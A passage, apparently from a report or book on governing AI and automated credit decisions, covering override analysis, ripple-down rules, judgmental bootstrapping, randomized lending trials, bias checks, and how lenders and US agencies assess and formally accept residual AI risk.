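The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, describes three kinds of override in *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a manual chapter whose text dates from 2007. Informational overrides use facts that the score leaves out, policy overrides follow special rules for certain applications, and intuitional overrides rely on judgement. Intuitional overrides are the hardest to turn into a rule because the reviewer hasn't named a fact that others could look for.

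The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes how to test low-side overrides (loans approved despite a score below the cut-off) in its handbook *Credit Card Lending*. Banks typically track the results by reason, score and approver. The handbook suggests comparing these loans with those that scored just above the cut-off. Reviewers picked the overrides individually, so those just below the cut-off should in theory do better than the loans just above it. If they do worse, the reviewers' reasons are probably not worth much.

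An illustration in the handbook shows how little data a bank may have for this. The cut-off appears to be a score of 650. About 5% of loans just above it went bad, compared with 8% of the 60 low-side overrides just below it. But 8% of 60 is about five loans and 5% is three, so the difference could easily be chance. The bank also refused 110 applicants who passed, and it has no results for any of them.

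Supervisors treat the number of overrides as a sign that something needs attention. The *Scoring and Modeling* chapter (2024) of the FDIC's manual compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off, though it allows for a temporary rise when a bank changes systems. If exceptions to lending policy are common, the bank may need to revise the policy or its tolerance for risk. The FDIC also warns that if there are too few exceptions, the policy may be so general that nothing counts as one.

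This advice comes from supervisors' experience, and neither agency reports an experiment on whether banks that follow it make better loans. Its legal status also weakened in April 2026, when US bank regulators withdrew their main guidance on models, including a bulletin in which the OCC (1997) reported that some banks made excessive overrides. The replacement, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank can still use the older methods to track overrides of a language model's recommendations, but it will have to adapt them itself.

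### Ripple-down rules

When a bank knows that a rule is wrong, it can rarely get a better one by asking an expert for the complete rule. According to *Ripple Down Rules*, a guide from the University of New South Wales, Compton and Jansen argued in 1990 that experts justify a conclusion in a particular context rather than explain how they reached it. They concluded that an organisation should collect expertise one case at a time. This fits Jensen and Meckling's point that people often learn only afterwards which fact mattered.

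Their method, called ripple-down rules, adds a rule only when the system gets a case wrong. Each rule keeps the case that prompted it, known as its cornerstone case. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with the first rule. If its condition holds, go to its exceptions. If not, go to the alternative, if there is one.
2. When no rules remain on that path, use the decision from the last rule whose condition held.
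3. If the reviewer disagrees, show her the new case beside the cornerstone case of the rule that produced the decision.
4. Ask her to choose a difference between them that justifies a different decision.
5. Make that difference the condition of a new rule, and attach the rule where the path ended.

Suppose the bank lends unless a rule requires refusal, and rule 1 is to refuse if the estimated probability of default is above 8%. The cornerstone case is a furniture shop that closed for three months because it couldn't afford stock. The bakery's estimate is 12%, so the bank would refuse it under rule 1. The reviewer compares the two firms and bases rule 2 on the difference that matters, which is that roadworks caused the bakery's gap and have since ended.

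The next applicant is a florist on the same street. The system now recommends a loan under rule 2, but the florist's customers never came back. The reviewer compares the florist with the bakery, whose takings recovered, and adds rule 3. The campsite meets the condition of rule 1 but not of rule 2, so the system recommends refusing it a loan. The reviewer compares the campsite with the furniture shop and adds rule 4 as an alternative to rule 2.

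| Rule | Condition | Decision | Cornerstone case | Next rule if true | Next rule if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimated probability of default is above 8% | Refuse | Furniture shop | 2 | None (lend) |
| 2 | Roadworks caused the gap in trading and have ended | Lend | Bakery | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Takings are still below 80% of their old level | Refuse | Florist | None | None |
| 4 | Takings stop in the same months every year and the yearly total is steady | Lend | Campsite | None | None |

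The florist meets the conditions of rules 1, 2 and 3, so the bank applies the last of these and refuses. Rule 3 can't affect the campsite or the furniture shop, because neither reaches it. This lets people correct the system easily while they are using it. On *Paul Compton's home page*, Compton lists the first such system in clinical use, which interpreted pathology reports and grew to 2,000 rules. Its main limitation was that it could give only one conclusion per case. Later versions can give several, such as "lend" and "ask for a guarantee".

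Comparison with a cornerstone case is a weak test of a new rule. The reviewer could have written "if the firm is a bakery, lend", which separates the bakery from the furniture shop but would also give loans to failing bakeries. A bank should therefore run each new rule on all its past applications. It should also treat the reviewer's rule as a proposal, because the right to put a rule into effect belongs to the credit committee.

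### Copying experts' decisions

Another method, judgmental bootstrapping, doesn't need reasons. It fits a statistical model to an expert's past decisions, without using data on how they turned out, then applies the model to new cases. The model can still outperform the expert because it applies the same rule every time, while people decide similar cases differently depending on their mood or what happened that morning.

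Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, tested this at a US company that sells metal to small manufacturers. It has no price list, so its 17 salespeople set a price for each request. For metal that costs *c* per pound and sells for *p*, the profit margin is

*m* = (*p* − *c*) / *p*.

Metal that costs $1.40 and sells for $2.60 has a margin of 46%. The researchers built a separate model for each salesperson by fitting

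log(*m* / (1 − *m*)) = customer effect + weights × facts about the order,

where the facts include the weight of the metal, its cost and how often the customer buys. The transformation on the left keeps every predicted margin between 0% and 100%. A version fitted to all 139,869 past pricing decisions together explained about two-thirds of the variation in them.

In an eight-day experiment with 2,075 quotes, salespeople entered their own price, then received an email that let them change it. For about 60% of the quotes, chosen at random, the email also gave the price from the model of their own past behaviour. Average profit per product line was $105.11 with the model's price and $94.16 without it, a gain of about 11%.

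The salespeople ignored most of the advice. They moved their price towards the model's in 19% of lines when they could see it, and in 14% when they couldn't. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, but acceptance was also higher on lines where the salesperson left the price alone (52% with the model's price shown, 45% without). Showing a salesperson a recommendation can't attract a customer if the price doesn't change. Salespeople chose which prices to change, so the comparison isn't exact, but some of the 11% gain was probably luck.

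Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also simulated what would happen if the models set prices alone. Expected profit was 4.9% higher than with the salespeople's prices, and 7.8% higher when another model sent about a third of quotes, mostly the unusual or complicated ones, to a salesperson. These figures depend on an estimate of how customers would have responded to prices nobody offered them.

Bootstrapping corrects inconsistency but preserves any mistake the expert makes every time. If a credit manager always underestimates campsites, so will a model of her decisions. But the model can help the bank check her reasons. If she gives "seasonal income" as her reason and the model shows that her decisions depend mostly on how long the owner has lived in the area, the bank should ask her about the difference.

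### Rewriting instructions and retraining

A system built on a language model follows written instructions as part of its decision rule, so a company can change the system's decisions by rewriting a sentence. Suppose the manufacturer tells its invoice agent to reject any invoice that differs from the order by more than 2%. Reviewers keep paying the rejected invoices and commenting that the difference is a delivery charge. A language model could group these comments and draft a new instruction to ignore delivery charges. When the manufacturer tests the new instruction on old invoices, most of the changed decisions are right, but a few fraudulent invoices with inflated delivery charges now get through. It changes the instruction to ignore delivery charges only up to €50 and tests again.

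Hospitals have found faults in alert rules from the reasons staff give for overriding them. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which staff kept overriding an alert that suggested insulin because the patient was already taking it. The alert's logic missed some earlier doses. In another project, a simple text classifier used override comments to find malfunctions in 26% of alert rules.

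Users at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee wrote 85,886 comments in a year, which would be hard work to read. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 and two physicians each summarise comments on eight alerts, and five experts rated the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored higher for completeness (3.4 out of 5 against 2.7). The researchers also call them significantly more useful, but that difference (4.0 against 3.9) narrowly missed the threshold they had set. GPT-4 is now an old model, so summarising comments shouldn't be the difficult part. The study didn't test whether the summaries led to better alerts.

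A summary may also accurately describe a complaint that is mistaken. If reviewers dislike a correct rule, a language model that turns their comments into instructions will remove the rule, so somebody still has to decide which of the five causes explains the comments.

Retraining changes the model itself by using corrected cases as examples. A company can't read a retrained model the way it can read an instruction, so it has to rely more on testing. It also has to be careful about which decisions it treats as correct. The busy loan officer described earlier accepted 54 of her 60 recommendations without checking them. If the bank retrains on all 60, it will mostly be training the system on its own unchecked recommendations. It should use cases that a reviewer investigated or that have a known outcome.

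New instructions and retraining can both change decisions that have nothing to do with the complaint. A ripple-down exception affects only the cases that reach it, but adding a sentence about delivery charges to a language model's instructions may also make it more lenient about other differences. The company should compare old and new decisions on all kinds of invoices, including those nobody complained about.

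### Fifty loans and a 92% repayment rate

Suppose the bank's managers grant 50 loans that the system recommended refusing, and give seasonal income as the reason each time. The borrowers repay 46 of them, or 92%, which is above the bank's break-even rate of 90%. The bank makes £3,000 on each of the 46, or £138,000, and loses £27,000 on each of the other four, or £108,000, so its profit is £30,000. It looks as if the bank should start lending to seasonal firms automatically.

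Fifty loans are too few to support that. One more default would have eliminated all the profit, and the 95% interval around the 92% runs from about 81% to 97%, so the true rate could be well below break-even.

The managers also picked these 50 firms, and may have chosen ones with loyal customers or careful owners. Suppose 200 seasonal firms applied that year and failed the score, and the managers refused the other 150. If only 129 of those 150 would have repaid, the repayment rate for all 200 would be 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. Lending to all 200 would have lost the bank £150,000, even though the managers' 50 loans made money.

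This is the selective labels problem from the bail study, and collecting more overrides won't solve it. After 5,000 hand-picked loans, the interval would be very narrow, but it would still apply only to the kind of firm that managers pick. The bank also wouldn't learn anything about the 150 firms by testing the new rule on past applications, because it never lent to them.

Lenders usually fill the gap by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved, a method called reject inference. The FDIC explains that lending to these applicants just to improve a model would cost too much and could do harm. But the estimate depends on assumptions about applicants for whom the bank has no results. If the bank assumes that the 150 firms resemble the 50, it will get 92% again.

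### A limited trial

The bank can get a reliable answer by lending to some of these firms at random. It first has to define "seasonal" precisely, for example as no takings in the same months for three years and a steady yearly total. It should also list exclusions, such as firms with signs of fraud. A computer then randomly chooses half of the qualifying firms that the bank would otherwise refuse, and the bank lends to those. Managers can't swap firms, because the loans would then be hand-picked again. The trial doesn't need results from the firms it leaves out, since the bank makes no profit or loss on a loan it refuses.

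If 282 of 300 borrowers (94%) repay, the interval runs from about 91% to 96%, and the bank can be fairly confident that these loans make money. If the rate is 92% again, the bank would need about 900 loans to get the whole interval above 90%. With 200 such firms a year and loans to half of them, it would take three years to make even 300 loans. A small lender may never make enough loans to settle the question and might do better to let managers continue deciding case by case.

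The trial could also lose money. At a true rate of 87.5%, the bank would lose an average of £750 per loan, or £225,000 on 300 loans. It can limit the loss by agreeing in advance to stop if 16 of the first 100 loans go bad, since the whole interval would then be below 90%. But defaults take time to appear. The OCC notes that many credit scores predict behaviour over 24 to 36 months, and that banks use missed payments in the early months as a warning. A failed loan can also hurt the borrower, who may have pledged a house, so the bank shouldn't include firms it expects the loan to ruin.

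Managers can still record which of the chosen firms they would have lent to. If those firms repay much more often than the others, the managers know something the definition misses, and the bank should let them keep their discretion. If both groups repay equally often, a written rule would work just as well and save the managers' time.

High-side overrides are cheaper to test, because these applicants passed the score and the bank has less reason to expect a loss. FICO suggests that lenders with many such refusals approve a small portion of them to see what happens. The bank would leave out the joinery, because its main customer was insolvent, but it could include firms that an officer refused because they "looked too risky".

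### When a rule copies reviewers' bias

A rule based on overrides can make one group's advantage permanent. Suppose 100 of the 200 seasonal firms belong to people who grew up in the area and 100 to people who moved to the country recently. The managers lent to 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. A model fitted to those decisions would favour the first group. Removing the owner's birthplace from the data wouldn't prevent this, because the model could use years at the same address instead.

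Repayments can give a hint of what happened. Suppose 36 of the 40 local owners repaid, and all 10 newcomers did. The managers may have held newcomers to a higher standard and turned away many who would have repaid. Ten loans are too few to establish that, but they are a good reason to have someone read the refused files without the owners' names. The random trial would also help, since it includes firms that managers would have passed over.

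The OCC warns that excessive overrides may indicate illegal discrimination. FICO advises lenders to check high-side overrides for disparate impact, meaning disadvantage to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A bank should make the same checks before it turns overrides into a rule, because any bias in them would then affect every applicant.

Leaving the decision to managers doesn't remove the bias, though. The bank can at least test a written rule on thousands of applications and see whom it excludes. The safest conditions are facts that matter to repayment and anybody can verify, such as three years of steady takings. "The owner seemed reliable" should not become a condition, even if managers often give it as a reason.

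### Who may change the rule

An exception for seasonal firms changes which firms pass the credit committee's cut-off, so the committee should approve it, even if managers have been making it informally for years. The FDIC warns that gradual changes in how staff apply a policy can alter a bank's risk without a formal decision, and expects examiners to look for them in the bank's change log.

| Step | Who is responsible | What they have to provide |
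|---|---|---|
| Propose | Any reviewer, with the head of small-business lending | The exact condition and the overrides behind it |
| Test on past cases | A team that did not write the rule | Every recommendation that would change, with results by group |
| Run silently | Data scientists | How often the rule applies to new applications |
| Approve | Credit committee | An owner, a limit on total lending and an end date |
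| Launch to a few | Head of small-business lending | A comparison with the old rule |
| Withdraw | Risk team | A list of decisions made under the rule |

Testing a proposed rule on past cases shows which recommendations would change, and somebody should read a sample of them. For example, the seasonal rule might also cover a building contractor whose only customer pays once a year, which is a very different risk from a campsite. The testers need to be independent of the people who proposed the rule, because those people will tend to notice the cases it gets right.

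In a silent run, the new rule processes live applications but nobody acts on the results. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes one at three hospital sites, where the project team ran three new alerts for emergency staff in the background for four weeks. The alerts would have appeared 844 times in about 9,000 patient visits. After the launch, the team monitored the alerts for another four weeks and asked staff why they hadn't followed them. A bank could use a silent run to find out that a rule meant for 200 firms a year actually applies to 2,000.

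The bank can then apply the new rule, which lenders call the challenger, to a small share of applicants and keep the existing rule, the champion, for the rest. The OCC describes it as prudent for a bank to commit in advance to limits on performance and to act when results fall outside them. Without such limits, the people who proposed the new rule can keep asking for more time to test it.

Withdrawing the rule should be easier than approving it, for the same reason that stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. The risk team should be able to suspend the rule as soon as defaults pass the agreed limit, but only the credit committee should be able to reinstate it. An end date also helps, because the rule then lapses unless someone argues for keeping it.

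The bank has to check what else depends on the rule before removing it. If it deletes rule 2 from the ripple-down example, it also cuts off rule 4, which the system reaches only through rule 2, and the campsite loses its exception. The bank can avoid this by giving rule 2 a condition that never holds. The bank will also need the system version in each override record to find the firms that got loans under the old rule. Those firms keep their loans, but the bank should watch them more closely and exclude them when estimating how well the restored rule performs.

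## How residual risk is assessed and accepted

Better rules reduce a lender's errors but never remove them all. Before the lender starts using a system, someone with the authority must assess the errors that will probably remain and decide whether to accept them.

Suppose a consumer lender wants an AI system to decide 40,000 small loan applications a year automatically. An error here means a decision that the lender would have made differently if it had known all the relevant facts. The lender can assess the risk in five steps:

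1. State the use and its limits. The system will decide on loans of up to €5,000 to people with a salary. Staff will handle everyone else, because the lender has tested the system only on salaried applicants.
2. Estimate the harm before and after safeguards. Without safeguards, the system gets 5% of decisions wrong. An automatic check that sends incomplete applications to staff lowers this to 2%. At an average loss of €500 per error, the expected loss falls from €1 million a year to €400,000.
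3. Record the uncertainty. The 2% comes from a careful review of 1,000 test decisions, 20 of which were wrong. The 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from €260,000 to €620,000.
4. Compare the result with the risk appetite. The board will tolerate an average loss of €500,000 a year and a loss of €1 million from any single event.
5. Reject the risk by not using the system, reduce it with more safeguards, transfer it to an insurer or supplier, or accept it.

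The estimate before safeguards shows how much the lender depends on them. If the check for incomplete applications stopped working, the expected loss would return to €1 million, twice what the board allows. The estimate after safeguards needs evidence that they work. The bank that refused the bakery a loan assumed that its loan officers would catch half of the wrongful refusals, but it never tested whether they did.

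### Why an average hides the worst year

So far, the lender has assumed that errors happen independently. A shared fault, such as a corrupted feed of credit records, could cause thousands of errors at once. Suppose a fault with a 2% chance of occurring each year would cause 4,000 extra errors and a loss of €2 million. This raises the expected annual loss by only €40,000 (2% of €2 million).

| | Chance in any year | Errors | Loss |
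|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 98% | About 800 | About €400,000 |
| Year with the shared fault | 2% | About 4,800 | About €2.4 million |
| Long-run average | | 880 | €440,000 |

An executive who may accept expected losses of up to €500,000 could sign for this system, although one bad year would cost nearly five times that limit. The chance of at least one such year over ten years is about 18%. Because her limit applies to average losses, it doesn't cover the event most likely to get the lender into serious trouble. That event would exceed the board's separate limit of €1 million for a single event.

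The lender now has to reduce the risk. It makes about 160 decisions per working day. If the fault makes a quarter of them wrong, it causes 40 errors a day, or 4,000 in 100 working days. If monitoring revealed the fault within 20 working days, the lender could limit the total to 800 errors and €400,000.

The lender may want the monitoring even if it costs €50,000 and lowers the average loss by only €32,000 a year, for the same reason people insure their houses. Insurance usually costs more than the average loss from fire, but an uninsured fire could ruin the owner.

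Transferring the risk to a supplier or insurer often protects against less than it seems to. If the supplier's contract caps compensation at €200,000, the supplier pays at most a tenth of a €2 million loss. An insurer might cover more of the lender's own losses, but the people the lender wrongly refused still wouldn't have their loans.

### Customers' losses and the company's gain

Suppose automation saves the lender €1 million a year in wages. Subtracting the €440,000 expected loss leaves a net gain of €560,000. If applicants bear 60% of the losses, for instance by paying more for credit elsewhere, the lender gains €824,000 and applicants lose €264,000. Judging the system by its net gain would let the lender harm applicants more whenever it saved more on wages, even though applicants get none of the savings.

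Compensation can make up for some of this harm, but only if the lender finds the applicants and pays them. The lender also has to know how the losses are spread. An average loss of €500 could mean that 780 people lose €100 each and 20 lose €16,100 each, perhaps because they couldn't repair a van they needed for work. The law also sets limits, because unlawful discrimination remains unlawful however much the lender saves on wages.

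The lender can reasonably compare the harm to applicants with the harm its old process caused. If staff used to make 1,200 errors a year and the new process makes 800, applicants as a group are better off. But some of the 800 errors may affect people whom the staff would have treated correctly. The lender should therefore record customers' losses separately and set limits for them, such as a maximum number of wrongful refusals and a maximum loss for any one person.

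### What a valid acceptance contains

An email that says "happy to proceed" doesn't establish what the sender accepted. The lender's record could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signatory | The name and post of an executive whose limits cover both the average loss and the largest single loss |
| Scope | Version 2.1, loans of up to €5,000, salaried applicants, at most 15,000 decisions in six months |
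| Stated risk | 2% of decisions wrong, possibly 3.1%, and up to €400,000 more from a shared fault; applicants bear about 60% |
| Conditions | Staff handle incomplete applications, monitoring runs daily, and refused applicants can appeal |
| Expiry date | Six months after launch |
| Events that reopen it | A new version, a new kind of applicant, an error rate above 3% in any month, or the failure of a safeguard |
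| Objections | The independent reviewer's doubts and the signatory's answers |

The lender caps the number of decisions because the error rate is uncertain. If the error rate is 3.1%, errors in 40,000 decisions a year would cost €620,000, which is over the board's limit. Errors in 30,000 decisions would cost €465,000. The lender can raise the cap once it has reviewed enough live decisions to estimate the error rate more precisely.

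When the acceptance expires, the system has to stop unless someone renews the acceptance, because otherwise the date is only a reminder. The lender therefore needs enough trained staff to process applications by hand for a while, or the signatory will have little choice but to renew.

A supplier's update can also invalidate a risk acceptance without anyone at the lender noticing. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract should require notice of changes, and the lender should rerun its tests after each change.

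### Larger risks and more senior signatures

The US military has one of the most detailed procedures for accepting risk. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, rates possible accidents by severity and probability and combines the two into a risk level. The higher the level, the more senior the person who must accept the risk, according to a policy quoted in a presentation published by NDIA (2015), a US defence industry association.

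| Risk level | Example | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| High | A death that is likely at some point in the system's life | Component Acquisition Executive, the top buying official of a military service or agency |
| Serious | A death that is unlikely but possible | An official at the level of a Program Executive Officer, who oversees several programmes |
| Medium | A death so unlikely that planners can assume it won't happen | Program Manager |
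| Low | A loss under $100,000 that is likely at some point | Program Manager |

The official has to accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it. For High and Serious risks, a user representative of equal rank to the official must also formally agree. Companies rarely have someone who does this for their customers. The lender could give the role to its head of customer complaints, though she would still work for the lender.

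The standard doesn't allow a gain in one area to cancel a harm in another. An accident that could kill someone falls in the most severe category even if it would cost very little money. The monetary thresholds would suit few lenders, because a loss of $1 million to $10 million could bankrupt a small company but falls in the second most severe category, "Critical". The Department of Defense lets programmes use different thresholds with formal approval.

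Assessors can also disagree about which probability term applies. The shared fault has an 18% chance of happening within ten years. One assessor might call that "unlikely, but possible", which makes a Critical loss a Medium risk, while another might call it "likely to occur sometime", which makes it Serious. This choice determines whether the Program Manager can sign alone, so programmes have to write down any numbers they use to define these terms.

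MIL-STD-882E also ranks safeguards by how well they work. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design that reduces it, then devices that interrupt an accident, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone for the two most severe categories. The bank that refused the bakery chose the weakest kind of safeguard when it told loan officers to watch for gaps in trading instead of correcting the score.

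An acceptance covers only the system as it was when the official signed. NDIA describes the acceptance as valid for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. If a known hazard turns out to be worse than expected, someone has to accept the revised risk.

The U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) makes the first formal change to the 2012 text. NDIA (2024) described plans for a successor, MIL-STD-882F, but a supplement the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued in May still refers to 882E.

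### Security, management standards and EU law

For information security, US agencies follow a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST SP 800-37 (Revision 2, 2018). A senior authorising official reads the security and privacy plans, the results of independent checks and the list of weaknesses still to fix. The official then either refuses or allows the system to operate, usually with conditions and an end date. Staff can prepare the case, but the official can't delegate accepting the risk. An agency that monitors a system continuously can replace the end date with regular reviews.

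ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems that any organisation can adopt, requires an organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating AI risks and accept the residual risks. But the organisation decides how senior these managers must be, so a company could comply while letting a junior manager accept a very large risk.

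Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". The provider has to judge the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole, since several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Like the US military, the EU prioritises design changes over information and training. Article 9 doesn't specify who at the provider makes the judgement or require a signature.

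The duty to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable falls on the provider rather than the deployer. If a lender buys its system, the provider will have judged the risk acceptable for lenders in general. The provider can't know that this lender has too few staff to handle appeals, so the lender needs to decide for itself whether to accept the risk.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The closest thing to an official procedure for accepting the risk of AI decisions is memorandum M-25-21 to US agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run. Its rules for accepting risk apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that a system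 that decides on federal loan applications is high-impact.

Before deploying such a system, an agency has to complete an impact assessment with seven parts:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the plans to reduce any harm
- a schedule for reassessment, including after significant changes
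- the costs and any savings
- the results of a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The signatory must receive the independent reviewer's comments before deciding. This makes it harder to claim later that nobody raised a problem, but the reviewer can't block the launch.

Vought tells agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risk, preferably those accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. These officials probably know the work best, and letting them decide without consulting agency leaders can save time. But they also have the most to gain from a launch. Unlike the military's procedure, M-25-21 doesn't require a more senior official to sign for a larger risk. It also sets no expiry date for the signature, although it schedules updates to the assessment.

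At the Department of Labor, both the part of the department that wants the system and the chief AI officer must sign the assessment, according to Kuppa's *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* (2025). If they disagree, the department does not authorise the use. If the chief AI officer's staff helped to build the system, an outside auditor checks it.

M-25-21 sets stricter rules for waiving a safeguard than for accepting the risk that remains. Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice, and the officer cannot delegate this power. The officer must explain in writing why the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm the waiver every year. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives goes further, allowing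 waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

Pilots are exempt from the required practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in to or out of a pilot when possible. Accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from authorising the information system it runs on, so an agency may need both the signature that M-25-21 requires and one from the authorising official.

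### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt these practices for high-impact AI or stop using it, and their progress was uneven. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported that agencies' 2025 inventories listed 445 high-impact uses, and that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some required risk information. One missing answer was enough for a use to count, so this doesn't mean that 85% were unsafe. But MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported before the deadline that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment.

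The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update.

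FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. The Department of Energy, one of those few, had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

The small number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can avoid the requirements by reclassifying a system. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot tools, as not high-impact. Brookings counted 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by saying that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision.

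Some downgrades are surely right, since a general writing assistant seldom decides anything, but others are hard to judge from outside. When Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, months late, it downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had listed. It also moved a tool for reading licence plates back to pilot status, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the update left this tool's safeguards section empty, where every entry had been marked "in-progress" before.

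Agencies may soon classify fewer hiring tools as high-impact. The government's personnel office advised in August that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

The public can't check who accepted the risk of a federal AI system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine risk management questions for deployed high-impact uses, on topics such as testing, training and appeals. None covers who signed off on the risk, when or on what conditions.

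If only high-risk systems need a senior signature, a company has a reason to rate its systems as lower risk. It should require the same signature to downgrade a system as to accept its risk, and keep the earlier assessment on file. It should also give every pilot an end date and a maximum number of decisions, so that nobody can run a full system and call it a pilot.

### When nobody knows the probability

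A common objection is that AI risk is too uncertain to quantify, and for rare faults this is largely correct. If the lender's system runs for five years without a shared fault, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The lender would need about 149 years without a fault to be equally confident that the chance is below 2%. No version of the system will last that long, and records from an old version may be of little use in judging a new one.

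The Department of Defense accepted a similar argument about software in 2012. According to MIL-STD-882E, the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data. Under the standard, how thoroughly engineers must examine the software therefore depends on the severity of the possible accident and the amount of control the software has. The table gives the requirements for a Critical loss.

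| What the software can do | What engineers must examine | Risk level if they don't finish |
|---|---|---|
| Act with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth testing | High |
| Act, but leave time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Requirements, architecture and design, with in-depth testing | Serious |
| Issue a command that someone else must complete, with independent backups | Requirements and architecture, with in-depth testing | Medium |
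| Inform a decision, when no one has to act on the information to prevent an accident | Safety testing | Low |

Under this approach, a risk is rated higher when less is known about it. A manager who skips the required work on the most autonomous software has to fund that work later or ask a senior official to accept a High risk. Companies could copy this rule with two changes. The first is to rely more on testing, because reading the code of a trained AI model reveals little about what it will do. The second is to count a reviewer as an independent safeguard only if the company has tested her, because many reviewers approve nearly everything.

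Even very rough estimates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of the lender's shared fault anywhere between 0.5% and 5%. The expected yearly loss is then between €10,000 and €100,000. But if the fault happens, the loss is €2 million in either case, which is over the board's limit. The lender therefore needs to limit the damage whichever expert is right, and it can do so with a cap on decisions or an automatic stop.

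Short expiry dates reduce risk only if the lender uses what it learns before each renewal. If the true chance of a fault is 20% a year, the chance in the first three months is only about 5%, but renewing the acceptance every three months without a review would bring the total back to 20%. At each renewal, the lender can compare its estimates with what happened. If it predicted an error rate of 1.3% to 3.1% and the actual rate was 4.5%, it should widen its other ranges as well.

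Critics of such estimates also worry that invented numbers will make a guess look scientific. This is a danger, especially if the people who want the launch choose the numbers. An independent reviewer can ask where each figure came from and whether a less favourable one would change the decision. If the lender can't put an upper limit on the loss, even with a cap and a way to stop the system, the signatory can't know what she is accepting. The lender should then run a trial small enough to limit the loss, or not use the system.

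## Who in the executive structure accepts AI risk

The consumer lender still has to decide who will formally accept the system's risk. The head of lending wants the system because it would save €1 million a year in wages. The chief AI officer's team built it, and the chief risk officer has to report its losses to the board. The chief executive could overrule all three, or the lender could leave the decision to a committee or the board.

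A good signatory understands what could go wrong, cares about the losses as well as the gains, can stop the system, and doesn't depend on the people who want to launch it. None of the candidates has all four qualities.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentives | Power to stop the system | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business executive | Knows the customers and the process, but less about the model | Gains from the launch | Full, within their own business | None |
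| Chief risk officer | Can compare the risk with others across the company | Gets blamed for losses but seldom credited for gains | Only if the board grants it | Strong, until they accept the risk themselves |
| Chief AI or technology officer | Knows best how the model fails | Usually judged on getting systems into use | Can switch it off | Weak if their own team built it |
| Committee | Broad, if the right people attend | Shares the blame among its members | None between meetings | Depends on its members |
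| Chief executive | Mostly from summaries | Pay usually depends on profit | Full | Above the departments, but not neutral |
| Board | Mostly from summaries | Longer-term than the executives' | Through the chief executive | Strong, if most directors come from outside |

### The executive who gains from the system

The head of lending may be the right person to accept the risk, even though she has the most to gain, because she is best placed to weigh the errors against the benefit and act on them. She can hire staff to handle appeals, limit the system to simpler loans or go back to the old process. If somebody else accepts the risk, she gets the savings without having to answer for the errors.

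The lender needs to correct the executive's incentives. The shared fault in its system has a 2% chance of occurring each year, so an executive who stays in the job for three years has a 94% chance of never seeing it. A yearly bonus would nearly always reward her for taking that risk. The lender can hold back part of the bonus for several years and charge the cost of errors to her budget. It should charge customers' losses to her budget too, because the lender bears only €176,000 of the €440,000 expected yearly loss.

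The chief AI officer knows more about how the model fails, but that knowledge doesn't determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in exchange for a cheaper service. A team that has spent a year building a system is also unlikely to recommend shelving it. Instead of accepting the risk, the chief AI officer should sign a statement of what the team tested, what it found and what it left untested.

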